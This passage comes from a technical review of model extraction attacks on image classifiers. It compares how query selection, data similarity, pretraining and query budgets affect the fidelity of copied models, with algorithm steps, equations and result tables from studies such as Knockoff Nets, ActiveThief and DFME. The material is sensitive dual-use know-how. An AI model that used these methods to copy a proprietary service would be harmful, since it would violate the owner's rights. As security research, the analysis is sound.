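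These gains may have required a great many queries. Under the settings above, one finished image can take 230 queries, 30 at the start and 20 in each round, even if the attacker stores the survivors' scores. Bărbălău and colleagues set no limit on queries because they wanted the highest possible accuracy. The search also gives the attacker a similar number of images for every class, whereas the model may rarely label unselected pictures of faces as certain monkey species. Part of the gain might come from this balance rather than from confidence.

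The finished images also suggest that inputs the model is sure of need not resemble the training data. One search started from a dog and ended with an image that the target classified as a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, with 99.98 percent confidence. Bărbălău and colleagues admit that it does not really look like a monkey; the dog's snout had turned into a red stain. They conclude that such images contain enough information to train a substitute even though they look different from the real ones.

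### Choosing images near the boundary

ActiveThief is the best-known attack that applies active learning to extraction. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an early version of it, sets out a loop:

1. Query the target with a small random sample from a public image collection, and train a first substitute on the answers.
2. Run the substitute on the images that remain.
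3. Use its predictions to choose the next batch, and query the target with that batch.
4. Retrain the substitute on everything collected so far, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In uncertainty sampling, the simplest way to choose a batch, the attacker picks the images the substitute model is least certain about. The attacker uses the substitute's certainty because learning the target's confidence on an image requires querying the target. The certainty reward in Knockoff Nets instead uses the target's confidence, after the attacker has queried it.

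The two rules can therefore favor the same query. Suppose the target gives an image a probability of 0.99 for "cat", while the substitute gives 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The image would earn a high certainty reward and also rank near the top in uncertainty sampling. It is probably a good query, since it is a clear case that the substitute hasn't learned yet.

Uncertainty sampling is known to work poorly with deep networks, so *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* includes two alternatives. The first is core-set selection, which aims for coverage. The attacker repeatedly adds the image that is farthest from everything already chosen:

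$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{x\in \text{pool}}\;\min_{x'\in \text{chosen}} d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the substitute's lists of probabilities for two images. The other alternative uses DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that switches a model's label. The attacker applies it to the substitute and queries the images that need the least change, because these should be closest to the boundary.

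Adversarial augmentation extends the DeepFool idea. The attacker alters an image until the substitute's label switches, then queries the target with both the original and the altered image. If the target gives both the same label, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place, and the attacker can correct it by retraining the substitute on the pair.

*INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) selects queries first for coverage and then for confidence. The attacker chooses the first batch by core-set selection, comparing the images directly, and trains a first substitute. For the second batch, the attacker picks the images that need the most change before the substitute's label switches. The attacker uses the target's answers to train an inversion model, which turns a label into a typical image of that class, then queries the target with varied copies of these reconstructed images and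 retrains the substitute.

Gong and colleagues varied the size of one batch at a time, holding the other two at 4,000 queries. Raising the core-set batch from 1,000 to 4,000 increased fidelity by 9.1 points for handwritten digits, 2.8 for traffic signs and 6.4 for CIFAR-10. The same increase in the confident batch added 1.1, 7.7 and 5.3 points. Neither kind of query was consistently more useful. Each increase also raised the total number of queries from 9,000 to 12,000, so some of the gain may come from having more data of any kind.

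Comparing ActiveThief with InverseNet does not show which selection rule is better, because the attacks differ in much more than their selection rules. According to figures compiled by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, ActiveThief reached a fidelity of 64.2 percent against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 queries when the target returned only labels, while InverseNet reached 75.4 percent. When the target returned probabilities, ActiveThief reached 77.3 percent and InverseNet 77.8 percent. The figures omit the target model's accuracy for both attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks can be compared with each other.

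### What selection added in 2025

In 2025, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber compared methods for selecting queries while keeping most other things fixed. Their attacker had a pool of 45,000 images from a diffusion model, received only labels from the target, and used a pre-trained network as the substitute. It attacked three CIFAR-10 models: a small network, a larger one trained from scratch, and a larger one with pre-training.

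Their version of active learning combines uncertainty and coverage. In each round, DeepFool produces a shortlist twice as long as the attacker needs, and core-set selection picks half of it. In adversarial augmentation, half of each new batch is random images and half is altered copies. They also tried the two methods together. The table shows the change in fidelity compared with random selection, in percentage points, from the worst to the best of the three targets.

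| Query budget | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 to +1.9 | −2.8 to −0.5 | −2.8 to −0.9 |
| 5,000 | −2.2 to +3.1 | −3.2 to +0.9 | −2.8 to +4.7 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 to +5.2 | −3.8 to +2.8 | +0.9 to +4.2 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 to +4.5 | −1.2 to +3.0 | −1.8 to +5.6 |
| 45,000 | not applicable | −1.1 to +0.9 | +0.3 to +1.7 |

Active learning helped against all three targets at 10,000 queries, but at 1,000 and 5,000 it could help or hurt. For the two larger targets, querying 10,000 images chosen by active learning gave higher fidelity than querying the whole pool of 45,000.

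The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each configuration has only one trained substitute. Against the pre-trained target, fidelity with random selection fell from 72.1 percent at 5,000 queries to 70.6 at 10,000 and 69.2 at 20,000. More data should not normally make a substitute worse, so random variation of a few points seems likely. The 5.0-point gain for this target at 10,000 queries is probably inflated by a low result for random selection.

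Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber suspect that active learning fails at small budgets because the first sample is too small for the substitute to learn which images are valuable. If the attacker starts with 200 images, about 20 per class, the substitute's boundary depends heavily on which 20 cats and 20 dogs happened to be in the sample. An image near that boundary may be an obvious cat, far from the target's boundary. Core-set selection does not fix this, because it measures distance using the same unreliable predictions. A larger first sample would give a better ranking, but with a budget of 1,000 queries it would leave few for the highest-ranked images.

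The selection method matters less at large budgets because the attacker leaves out fewer inputs. A budget of 20,000 queries covers almost half of the pool, and 45,000 covers all of it.

Adversarial augmentation was less reliable, perhaps because half of each new batch consists of near copies of images that the attacker is querying anyway. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found that between 0 and 16 percent of the altered images that fooled the substitute also fooled the target, so the target usually gives an altered copy the same label as the original. They suspect that DeepFool's changes are too small to shift the boundary much.

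### Does confidence help apart from similarity?

Uncertain images did poorly in Orekondy and colleagues' Knockoff Nets experiments and fairly well in the 2025 experiments of Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, probably mostly because the image pools differed. Most photographs in the combined Knockoff Nets pool had nothing to do with any one target's task, so uncertain answers tended to come from irrelevant images. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber generated their images to approximate the target's own domain, so an uncertain image was more likely to be a difficult example of a relevant class. An attacker with a mixed pool might do best to use the target's confidence to find relevant categories and the substitute's uncertainty to choose images within them.

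It is harder to tell whether confident inputs are useful in themselves or only because they lead the attacker to data like the training data. The reward comparison by Orekondy and colleagues comes closest to a test, because it compared certainty with uncertainty on the same pool and with the same query budget. But the pool contained the target's training images, so the categories with the most confident answers were often also the most similar to the training data. When those images were missing, most of the benefit of adaptive sampling disappeared, as one would expect if certainty had mainly helped the attacker find the training data.

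Gong and colleagues compared images the model was sure of with random images from the same pool, using 10,000 queries for each. The high-confidence images produced reconstructions closer to the target's training images, lowering the average squared error by 29 percent for handwritten digits, 5 percent for traffic signs and less than 1 percent for CIFAR-10. However, the experiment measured the quality of reconstructions, not the fidelity of a substitute model, and it had no low-confidence group.

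Shafran and colleagues doubt that the rule for selecting queries matters much compared with the data it selects from. They argue that access to original data explains most of the improvement reported for active learning, as it does for extraction in general. The 2025 gains are some evidence against a strong version of this view, since that attacker had no original data, but they were a few points at best.

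None of these experiments separates the effect of the target's confidence from the effect of similarity to its training data. To separate them, a researcher would need a pool that excludes the target's training images, and a measure of similarity to those images that doesn't depend on the target's outputs. The researcher could then pick two groups of images that are equally similar to the training images, one with high-confidence outputs and one with low-confidence outputs, and train a substitute on each with the same number of queries. If the two substitutes were equally good, confidence would be useful to an attacker only as a way to find similar data.

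## How much does extraction improve when the query images resemble the training images?

A better rule for choosing queries from a given pool of images often improves the substitute model by only a few percentage points, while replacing the pool can have a much larger effect. In published tests, substitutes for the same classifier have ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on which images the attacker sent. But image collections differ in many ways besides their similarity to the target model's training data, so not all of that range can be attributed to similarity.

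### Photographs with no planned connection to the task

Knockoff Nets provides the best-known evidence that an attacker can extract a model without images similar to its training data. Orekondy and colleagues queried their four targets with photographs from ImageNet (1.2 million), OpenImages (550,000) and the combined pool, and also queried each target with its own training images. The combined pool includes those training images, but any overlap between them and ImageNet or OpenImages was coincidental.

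The table gives the substitute's accuracy in percent when the attacker picked images at random. The number in parentheses is the relative accuracy, or the substitute's accuracy divided by the target's. The attacker sent 60,000 queries from each of the three large pools.

| Target's task | Target's own accuracy | Queries: target's training images | Queries: combined pool | Queries: ImageNet | Queries: OpenImages |
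|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 78.8 | 82.6 (1.05) | 76.6 (0.97) | 75.4 (0.96) | 73.6 (0.93) |
| Bird species | 76.5 | 70.3 (0.92) | 68.3 (0.89) | 68.0 (0.89) | 65.6 (0.86) |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9 | 74.4 (0.99) | 68.3 (0.91) | 66.5 (0.89) | 69.9 (0.93) |
| Eye disease | 58.1 | 54.3 (0.93) | 48.9 (0.84) | 47.7 (0.82) | 47.0 (0.81) |

The target's training images gave the best copy every time, but only by 2 to 9 percentage points over ImageNet or OpenImages. The combined pool did about as well as those two, because a random sample from it contains very few of the target's training images. Surprisingly, the bird substitutes reached 86 to 89 percent of the target's accuracy even though more than 90 percent of the bird species never appeared among the ImageNet or OpenImages queries. Since the choice between ImageNet and OpenImages made little difference, Orekondy and colleagues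 concluded that "any large diverse set of images makes for a good transfer set" (a good set of queries).

The table understates the value of similar images, though, because the attacker had fewer of them. The bird classifier had only about 6,000 training images, and these gave a slightly better copy than 60,000 ImageNet photographs. For the other three targets, the attacker had between 14,000 and 34,000 training images. An attacker who pays for each query would probably care more about needing fewer queries than about the few points of accuracy.

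Relative accuracy also makes the eye-disease substitutes look better than they are. That test has five equally common classes, so guessing gets 20 percent right. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the substitute made with ImageNet recovered 73 percent of the target's performance instead of 82 percent, and the one made with the training images recovered 90 percent. The correction makes almost no difference for the bird classifier, which has 200 species.

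Some services also give no useful answer to an unrelated image. Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial service that finds faces in a picture and returns probabilities for the characteristics of each face. They used only face images, because a picture without a face would have wasted a query. The faces came either from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, or from cropped OpenImages pictures. The copies reached 76 to 82 percent of the service's performance for about $30 in fees. Variety among the faces helped, as the copy trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 82 percent on test images from both collections.

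### Image sets that are less and less similar

In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues got much larger differences by using less suitable images. They copied two classifiers that returned probabilities. One was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the other was trained to read digits from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each set of query images, they used at most 50,000 different images, tried several training settings and reported the best accuracy.

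| Query images | Copy of the CIFAR-10 target (%) | Copy of the SVHN target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 93.5 | not tested |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.6 | 96.3 |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | not tested | 96.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2 | 89.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 84.1 |
| *Target's own accuracy* | 95.5 | 96.2 |

For the CIFAR-10 target, switching the query images from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowered the copy's accuracy by only 1.7 points, while switching to house numbers lowered it by 29 points. With noise, the copy did no better than guessing. Truong and colleagues attribute the good result for CIFAR-100 largely to its shared origin with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have different classes, but both are subsets of TinyImages, a larger collection.

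The digit reader was much easier to copy. Pictures of animals and vehicles worked almost as well as house numbers, and even noise produced a copy with 84 percent accuracy. Truong and colleagues conclude that similar images are critical for complex tasks but matter much less for simple ones.

The variety of the query images may explain the same results. Against both targets, CIFAR-10 images worked well, MNIST images worked worse, and noise worked worst. MNIST images gave a worse copy of the digit classifier than CIFAR-10's color pictures of subjects such as frogs and trucks, even though MNIST has the same ten classes as SVHN. The MNIST images are all grayscale handwritten digits, so they vary less than the CIFAR-10 images.

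A result in *MAZE* (2020) is ambiguous in the same way. When the attacker queried a classifier of FashionMNIST clothing pictures with MNIST digits, the copy had only 0.41 times the target's accuracy. *MAZE* attributes the failure to the digits not being representative of clothing. That is surely part of the reason, but handwritten digits also vary little, which may have contributed.

The benefit of using query images that resemble the training images depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. ImageNet and OpenImages contain a huge range of objects, backgrounds and textures, so switching from them to the training images improves extraction modestly, while switching from handwritten digits improves it enormously. The small effect of similarity in the Knockoff Nets table is therefore compatible with the large effect in the CIFAR-10 column above.

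### The attack under less favorable conditions

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class. Their relative accuracies for everyday objects and birds, 0.97 and 0.92, were close to the original results. On two new targets, they reached 0.97 for traffic signs and 0.93 for CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign result is good support for the original claim, since ImageNet shares no labels with that task. For eye disease, the relative accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.82 in the original. Atli and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between their target model's outputs on the queries and those of the original target.

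They then made the queries less varied by sending retina photographs to the other four targets. The copies had accuracies of only 4 to 42 percent. The retina collection is large, with more than 85,000 training images, but they all show the same thing. This result supports the word "diverse" in Orekondy and colleagues' conclusion, but it does not isolate the effect of diversity, because retina photographs are also very unlike photographs of birds or traffic signs.

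The attack also got weaker when the target returned only the predicted label instead of the full list of probabilities. The table compares the two cases, again with ImageNet queries.

| Target's task | Classes | Copy's accuracy with probabilities (%) | With labels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5 | 41.9 |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8 | 18.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
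| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1 | 53.6 |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |

Atli and colleagues suggest that the loss grows with the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 possibilities. The copies of the two targets with the most classes lost the most. But the copy of the CIFAR-10 target, which has ten classes, lost 17 points, while the copy of the traffic-sign target, which has 43, lost less than one. The results for copies made with probabilities also differ from those in the reproduction, where the bird copy reached 70.9 percent, so only comparisons within each row are reliable.

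Random photographs were enough to extract the bird classifier only if it returned its probabilities. Atli and colleagues did not repeat the labels-only attack with bird photographs, so their results don't show whether similar images make up for the missing probabilities. If they do, an attacker facing a labels-only service would have a stronger reason to look for similar images.

### Shared classes

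Researchers often describe how similar two image collections are by the classes they share. Orekondy and colleagues calculated the percentage of each target's labels that also appear in ImageNet and in OpenImages. The overlap was 42 and 44 percent, respectively, for everyday objects, 15 and 6 percent for indoor scenes, 1 and 0.5 percent for birds, and zero for eye disease.

These percentages predict the attack's success only roughly. With ImageNet queries, the copy of the object classifier, which had the most overlap, had the highest relative accuracy, and the copy of the eye-disease classifier, which had none, had the lowest. But the copies of the bird and indoor-scene classifiers did equally well, despite overlaps of 1 and 15 percent. The indoor-scene copy did better with OpenImages queries, even though the overlap was smaller.

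One problem with counting shared labels is that it misses similar images whose labels differ. ImageNet has photographs of goldfinches, house finches, juncos and many other birds, and the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets learned to query these categories, among others, when it attacked the bird classifier. A photograph of a finch is presumably useful for copying a model that distinguishes sparrows, even if no label matches. The same problem arises with CIFAR-10, which Atli and colleagues first describe as having no labels in common with ImageNet but later say contains the same families of classes.

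An attacker may be able to judge class coverage better from the target's answers to the queries than from the names of the classes. When Atli and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model, the target labeled few of the ImageNet photographs "horse" or "deer". The copy's accuracy was 79 percent on horses and 84 percent on deer, compared with 96 and 95 percent for the target. On automobiles, the copy was only two points worse than the target. An attacker could look for more images that the target labels as horses, which would make the queries more balanced and more similar to the training data.

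Leaving classes out of the queries doesn't always hurt the copy this much. In the experiment by Truong and colleagues, removing half of the digits from the SVHN queries lowered the copy's accuracy from 96.3 to 96.1 percent. The copy must have learned to read the missing digits from the target's answers about the others. This again suggests that digit reading is easy to copy, so the result may not hold for a bird classifier.

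### Pretraining

The attacker's substitute model often learns from other images besides the queries. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, both the target and the substitute were pretrained on ImageNet, so the substitute could recognize many birds and objects before the attacker sent any queries. If the attacker then queried the target with ImageNet photographs, these came from the same collection used to pretrain both networks. Unrelated queries may work well here because the two models already have so much in common.

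Atli and colleagues tested this by attacking two smaller targets that had no pretraining, while the substitute remained a pretrained ResNet-34 image network. With ImageNet queries, relative accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.60 for traffic signs and from 0.93 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10. The difference in architecture between these targets and the substitute is probably not the main reason for the drop. When they kept the pretrained targets and used a different pretrained network, VGG16, as the substitute, relative accuracy was still 0.92 for traffic signs and 0.88 for CIFAR-10.

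In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with their two larger CIFAR-10 targets, which have the same architecture but differ in pretraining. The substitute was a smaller network without pretraining, and it received only a label for each of 45,000 images. The table gives the substitute's fidelity.

| Query images | Target trained from scratch (%) | Pretrained target (%) |
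|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Generated images | 68.3 | 51.0 |

With CIFAR-10 queries, extraction worked almost equally well whether or not the target and the substitute had the same kind of pretraining. With generated images, a mismatch in pretraining lowered the result by 17 points. Similar queries seem to make up for the mismatch, so their measured benefit depends on the networks. It was 23 points against the target with matching pretraining and 39 points against the other.

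Pretraining can also expose the substitute model to the target's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues point to extraction experiments by Zhang and others (not the OpenOOD team) in which the images used to pretrain the substitute overlapped with that data. An attacker who is supposed to have only unrelated images then starts with a substitute that has already learned from some of the original ones.

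### Difficulty and unequal budgets

Two image sets can show the same classes but differ in how hard they are to classify. Oliynyk and colleagues checked this by testing each substitute on images held back from the attacker's own collection. In attacks on the smallest of their three targets, a substitute trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 images correctly labeled only 67 percent of the held-back CINIC-10 images, while one trained on generated images correctly labeled 93 percent of the held-back generated images. The CINIC-10 substitute was still better at classifying CIFAR-10, the task the attacker wanted to copy.

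They conclude that images harder than the original data are more useful to an attacker than easier ones. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the two collections differ in many other ways. But it does show that replacing CINIC-10 with generated images changes difficulty as well as similarity. It also means that an attacker with easy images is likely to overestimate how good the copy is, since they may have no other images to test it on.

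Comparisons can also mislead when the number of queries differs. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied several image classifiers. Every copy reached at least 93.7 percent of its target's performance when the attacker used only photographs unrelated to the target's task, and at least 98.6 percent when the attacker added relevant ones. Because adding relevant images also increased the number of queries, their relevance may not explain the whole gain.

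However, adding images also adds queries, so this comparison does not hold the number of queries fixed. Correia-Silva and colleagues also compared the two kinds of images separately, and in some settings the irrelevant images gave the better copy, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the attack with irrelevant images used significantly more queries. An attacker with enough irrelevant images can therefore match one with fewer relevant images, but the result doesn't show that the two kinds are equally useful per query.

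Unequal budgets therefore make similar images look more valuable in some comparisons and less valuable in others. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, the attacker had fewer images when they came from the target's own training data, which makes similar images look less valuable. Adding relevant images to the Copycat attack increases the total number of images, so the relevant ones look more valuable than they would under an equal budget. They look less valuable when compared with a much larger set of irrelevant images. Truong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same budget for all their image collections.

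### The target's training images or new ones like them

An attacker is more likely to have fresh in-distribution data, such as X-rays of other patients from the same hospital, than the data the owner used to train the target. Yet many experiments use the original training data to represent perfectly similar queries. Orekondy and colleagues queried their targets with the images they had trained them on. Truong and colleagues say that querying their CIFAR-10 target with CIFAR-10 images resembles ordinary distillation, in which one network learns from another using the original training data. When such an attack beats one that uses ImageNet photographs, its queries differ both because they come from the right distribution and because the target has already learned the correct answers to them.

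The second change could matter a good deal. After training, a classifier usually gives the correct label for nearly all of its training images, so an attacker who queries it with those images gets back nearly the owner's labeled dataset and can train a good model on it. This may partly explain why the copy of the object classifier in the Knockoff Nets experiments was more accurate than the target, at 82.6 percent against 78.8. Orekondy and colleagues give a different explanation, that learning from probabilities instead of hard labels helps a model generalize.

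That explanation can't account for a similar result from Oliynyk and colleagues, because their attacker received only labels. They queried the from-scratch CIFAR-10 target with 45,000 of its own training images. The pretrained substitute reached 96.7 percent accuracy, three points above the target. Pretraining probably helped, since the target had none. But the substitute was not a faithful copy. Its fidelity was 93.5 percent, and on the test images it reproduced 98 percent of the target's correct answers but only 21 percent of its mistakes.

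New images from the same source might therefore be more useful than the training images to an attacker who wants high fidelity. The target makes more mistakes on new images, and the attacker can only learn those mistakes by seeing some of them. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compares the two kinds of images using the same number of queries. Mistakes may also be hard to copy, as Oliynyk and colleagues argue.

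Baltz and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing every dataset into 60 percent for training the target, 20 percent for the attack and 20 percent for testing, so the attacker's queries were new to the target. Fidelity was still about 96 percent for chest X-rays, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the exact training images to get a close copy. But they didn't run the attack with the training images or with images from another source, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps to use the exact training images or images from the same source.

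### Measuring the distance between image sets

All of these comparisons would be easier to interpret if researchers measured how far the query images are from the training images. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures this distance and relates it to the copy's fidelity.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that comparing named datasets doesn't measure distance. They therefore also blended images from two collections. If $x_t$ is a CIFAR-10 image and $x_s$ is an image from SVHN or MNIST, the query is

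$$x=(1-\lambda)\,x_t+\lambda\,x_s.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the attacker sends pure CIFAR-10 images, and at $\lambda=1$ none of the CIFAR-10 image is left. The copy's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased, as one would expect if similarity helps. But a half-and-half blend shows a faint frog behind a faint house number, which no normal photograph would. Because $\lambda$ only sets how much of the original image remains, it doesn't measure the distance between two collections of normal photographs.

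Atli and colleagues provide a more natural measure of similarity. They trained a detector to tell ImageNet queries from each target's own kind of images, so that the owner could block suspicious queries. If two collections are very similar, the detector should do little better than guessing. The detector's accuracy in the table is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of images, so guessing would give 50 percent.

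| Target's task | Detector's accuracy (%) | Copy's relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 60 | 0.97 |
| Bird species | 93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 0.97 |
| Eye disease | 99 | 0.75 |

The distance between the query and training images explains little by itself in these results. The detector distinguished traffic signs and retina photographs from ImageNet equally easily, yet the copy of the traffic-sign model was nearly as accurate as its target and the copy of the eye-disease model was much worse. The detector may also have responded to differences that don't affect extraction, such as blur from enlarging the small traffic-sign images.

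Five different tasks are too few to separate the effect of distance from that of task difficulty. Separating them would require keeping the target fixed and varying only the queries. Atli and colleagues also tested the detector on OpenImages queries, which it recognized about as well as ImageNet queries, but they did not report the accuracy of copies made with OpenImages. For the retina queries, they reported the accuracy of the copies but did not test the detector.

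## How many extra queries make up for dissimilar data?

An attacker who can't get images like the target's training images can send more of the images they have. How well this works depends on how many of these images it takes to replace one in-distribution image without lowering the copy's fidelity. To measure this, researchers need to test several query budgets and several sources of images, with the same target and substitute throughout.

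### Three sources and five budgets

Oliynyk and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their three CIFAR-10 models, which returned only labels, in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They queried the models with 1,000 to 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 or a diffusion model. The table gives the fidelity, in percent, of a pretrained ResNet-18 trained to copy a pretrained ResNet-34, a larger network of the same family, using randomly chosen images.

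| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| 5,000 | 88.9 | 84.1 | 72.1 |
| 10,000 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 70.6 |
| 20,000 | 94.1 | 89.1 | 69.2 |
| 45,000 | 95.4 | 91.8 | 74.0 |

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker reached a fidelity of 82.7 percent. CINIC-10 images fell short of that at 1,000 queries and passed it at 5,000, so the break-even point lies somewhere in between. Fidelity tends to rise by similar amounts each time the number of queries doubles, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. If CINIC-10 gave a fidelity of $F_1$ with $n_1$ queries and $F_2$ with $n_2$, the number needed to reach a fidelity of $F$ is about

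$$n=n_1\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{\frac{F-F_1}{F_2-F_1}}.$$

For 82.7 percent this gives $1{,}000\times 5^{0.87}$, or about 4,100 images. The next table repeats the calculation for all three targets.

| CIFAR-10 images to replace | Pretrained ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 from scratch | Small network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,100 | 5,400 | 7,100 |
| 5,000 | 19,100 | 29,500 | 38,600 |
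| 10,000 | over 45,000 | over 45,000 | over 45,000 |

The attacker therefore needed four to eight times as many CINIC-10 images as CIFAR-10 images to reach the same fidelity. This estimate is rough because each fidelity value comes from a single trained substitute.

Matching a larger set of CIFAR-10 images by using more CINIC-10 images may be impractical. Against the pretrained target, the CINIC-10 copy disagreed with the target on 15.9 percent of test images after 5,000 queries and 8.2 percent after 45,000, so nine times as many queries cut the disagreement roughly in half. If that trend continued, the attacker would need over 300,000 CINIC-10 images, more than the dataset contains, to do as well as with 45,000 from CIFAR-10.

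CINIC-10 includes all of CIFAR-10, which makes up 60,000 of its 270,000 images, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 1,100 CIFAR-10 images. Those alone could explain why 5,000 CINIC-10 images did about as well as 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) don't say whether they removed the overlap. But Oliynyk (2023) removed it in *Man of Steal*, an earlier thesis, leaving 70,000 images in each of CINIC-10's three parts. The thesis used the same image prompts and split sizes, so the 2025 experiments probably used the filtered images too.

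The number of CINIC-10 images needed to replace one CIFAR-10 image also depends on the substitute model. By the same calculation, an attacker who used a small network without pretraining needed only about two to three. After 1,000 queries, this attacker's copy of the pretrained target had a fidelity of only 48 percent with CIFAR-10 and 39 percent with CINIC-10, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that similarity matters less in absolute terms. But a substitute without pretraining improves quickly with more data of either kind, so the attacker can close this nine-point gap with fewer than 1,000 extra queries. A pretrained substitute improves more slowly after its first thousand images and needs about 3,000 extra queries to close a gap of the same size.

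Often, even 45,000 generated images did not make up for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet-18 substitutes did better with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against every target. A pretrained ResNet-34 substitute did slightly better with the 45,000 generated images against one of the three targets. Only the substitute without pretraining matched its CIFAR-10 results against all three targets, and it took between 11,000 and 31,000 generated images to do so.

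Sending more generated images helped so little because the substitute soon had almost nothing left to learn from them. The copy of the pretrained target agreed with it on 95.5 percent of held-back generated images after 1,000 queries and 97.5 percent after 45,000. On held-back CINIC-10 images, agreement rose from 72 to 83 percent over the same range, so the substitute was still learning from CINIC-10 queries. Extra queries can make up for dissimilar data only while they produce outputs from the target that the substitute can't yet predict.

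The generated images were probably too uniform. In the thesis, Oliynyk made all 5,000 cat images with the prompt "cat photo", and all the truck images with "truck photo". Some images were also wrong, such as a deer with two heads or a dog made from the cat prompt. Images of the wrong animal should do little harm in extraction, because the attacker trains on the target model's label, not the prompt. A shortage of unusual cats is harder to fix, because another 5,000 images from the same prompt would mostly show typical cats.

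### Adding other images to a few good ones

Shafran and colleagues varied how much of the target's training set the attacker had. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.54 percent accurate and returned probabilities. The attacker's copy reached 79.21 percent accuracy with a random 10 percent of the training images (5,000) and 92.09 percent with half of them. Oliynyk and colleagues got about 89 percent from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images even though they received only labels, probably because their substitute was pretrained.

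Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker fill the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other images. This gained an attacker with 1 percent of the training images up to 50 percent (apparently percentage points), but an attacker with half of the training images gained at most 1.4 percent.

An attacker with 500 CIFAR-10 images and 49,500 photographs of house numbers reached 75.3 percent accuracy, compared with 79.2 percent for an attacker with only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, each additional CIFAR-10 image therefore improved accuracy more than 11 times as much as each photograph of a house number. When random noise replaced the house numbers, accuracy was only 47.2 percent.

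CIFAR-100 images were far better substitutes for CIFAR-10 images than house numbers were. Truong and colleagues reached 93.5 percent with 50,000 CIFAR-100 images and no CIFAR-10 images. Against the same target, Shafran and colleagues reached 92.1 percent with 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, so two CIFAR-100 images were worth at least one CIFAR-10 image. The comparison slightly favors CIFAR-100 because Truong and colleagues reported the best of several training settings. Still, for this target, replacing one CIFAR-10 image took about two CIFAR-100 images or more than 11 house-number images.

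An attacker needs less data to copy a model whose task is easier. For a model that reads house numbers, 5 percent of the training data was enough. The size of the target model, by contrast, made hardly any difference on CIFAR-10.

Shafran and colleagues also found that an attacker with in-distribution images got about the same accuracy by training on the target's probabilities, its labels, or the true labels. Querying the target saved this attacker only the work of labeling images. Probabilities helped mainly when the attacker had few CIFAR-10 images and added very different ones. With 1 percent of the training images plus noise, switching from labels to probabilities raised accuracy from 26.4 to 47.2 percent. With 10 percent plus noise, the same switch raised it only from 81.3 to 82.6 percent.

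### Generating images during the attack

An attacker with no images at all can train a generator while querying the target. Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), the attack by Truong and colleagues, and *MAZE* both work this way:

1. The generator, which starts out untrained, turns lists of random numbers into images.
2. The attacker sends the images to the target and trains the substitute to reproduce its probabilities.
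3. The attacker adjusts the generator so that the target and the substitute disagree more about the next images.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the query budget runs out.

The generator and the substitute therefore pull in opposite directions. Writing $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from a random list $z$, and $d$ for the difference between two sets of probabilities, the attacker is trying to solve

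$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[d\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The generator only has to find inputs on which the substitute disagrees with the target, and it gets no reward for making them realistic. The aim is for a substitute with no large disagreements left to match the target on real images too.

The third step makes the attack expensive. To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how a small change to the image would affect the disagreement. The attacker can calculate this for the substitute, but DFME and *MAZE* have to estimate it for the target with more queries. If $D(x)$ is the disagreement on an image $x$, the attacker makes a tiny change of size $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $u$, queries the target again and computes

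$$\frac{D(x+\varepsilon u)-D(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This shows the effect of changing the image in one direction, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change independently. Testing a few directions per image gives only a noisy estimate, so the generator improves slowly and needs many rounds. The confidence-guided search for purchase records, which used 4.7 million queries, had a similar problem.

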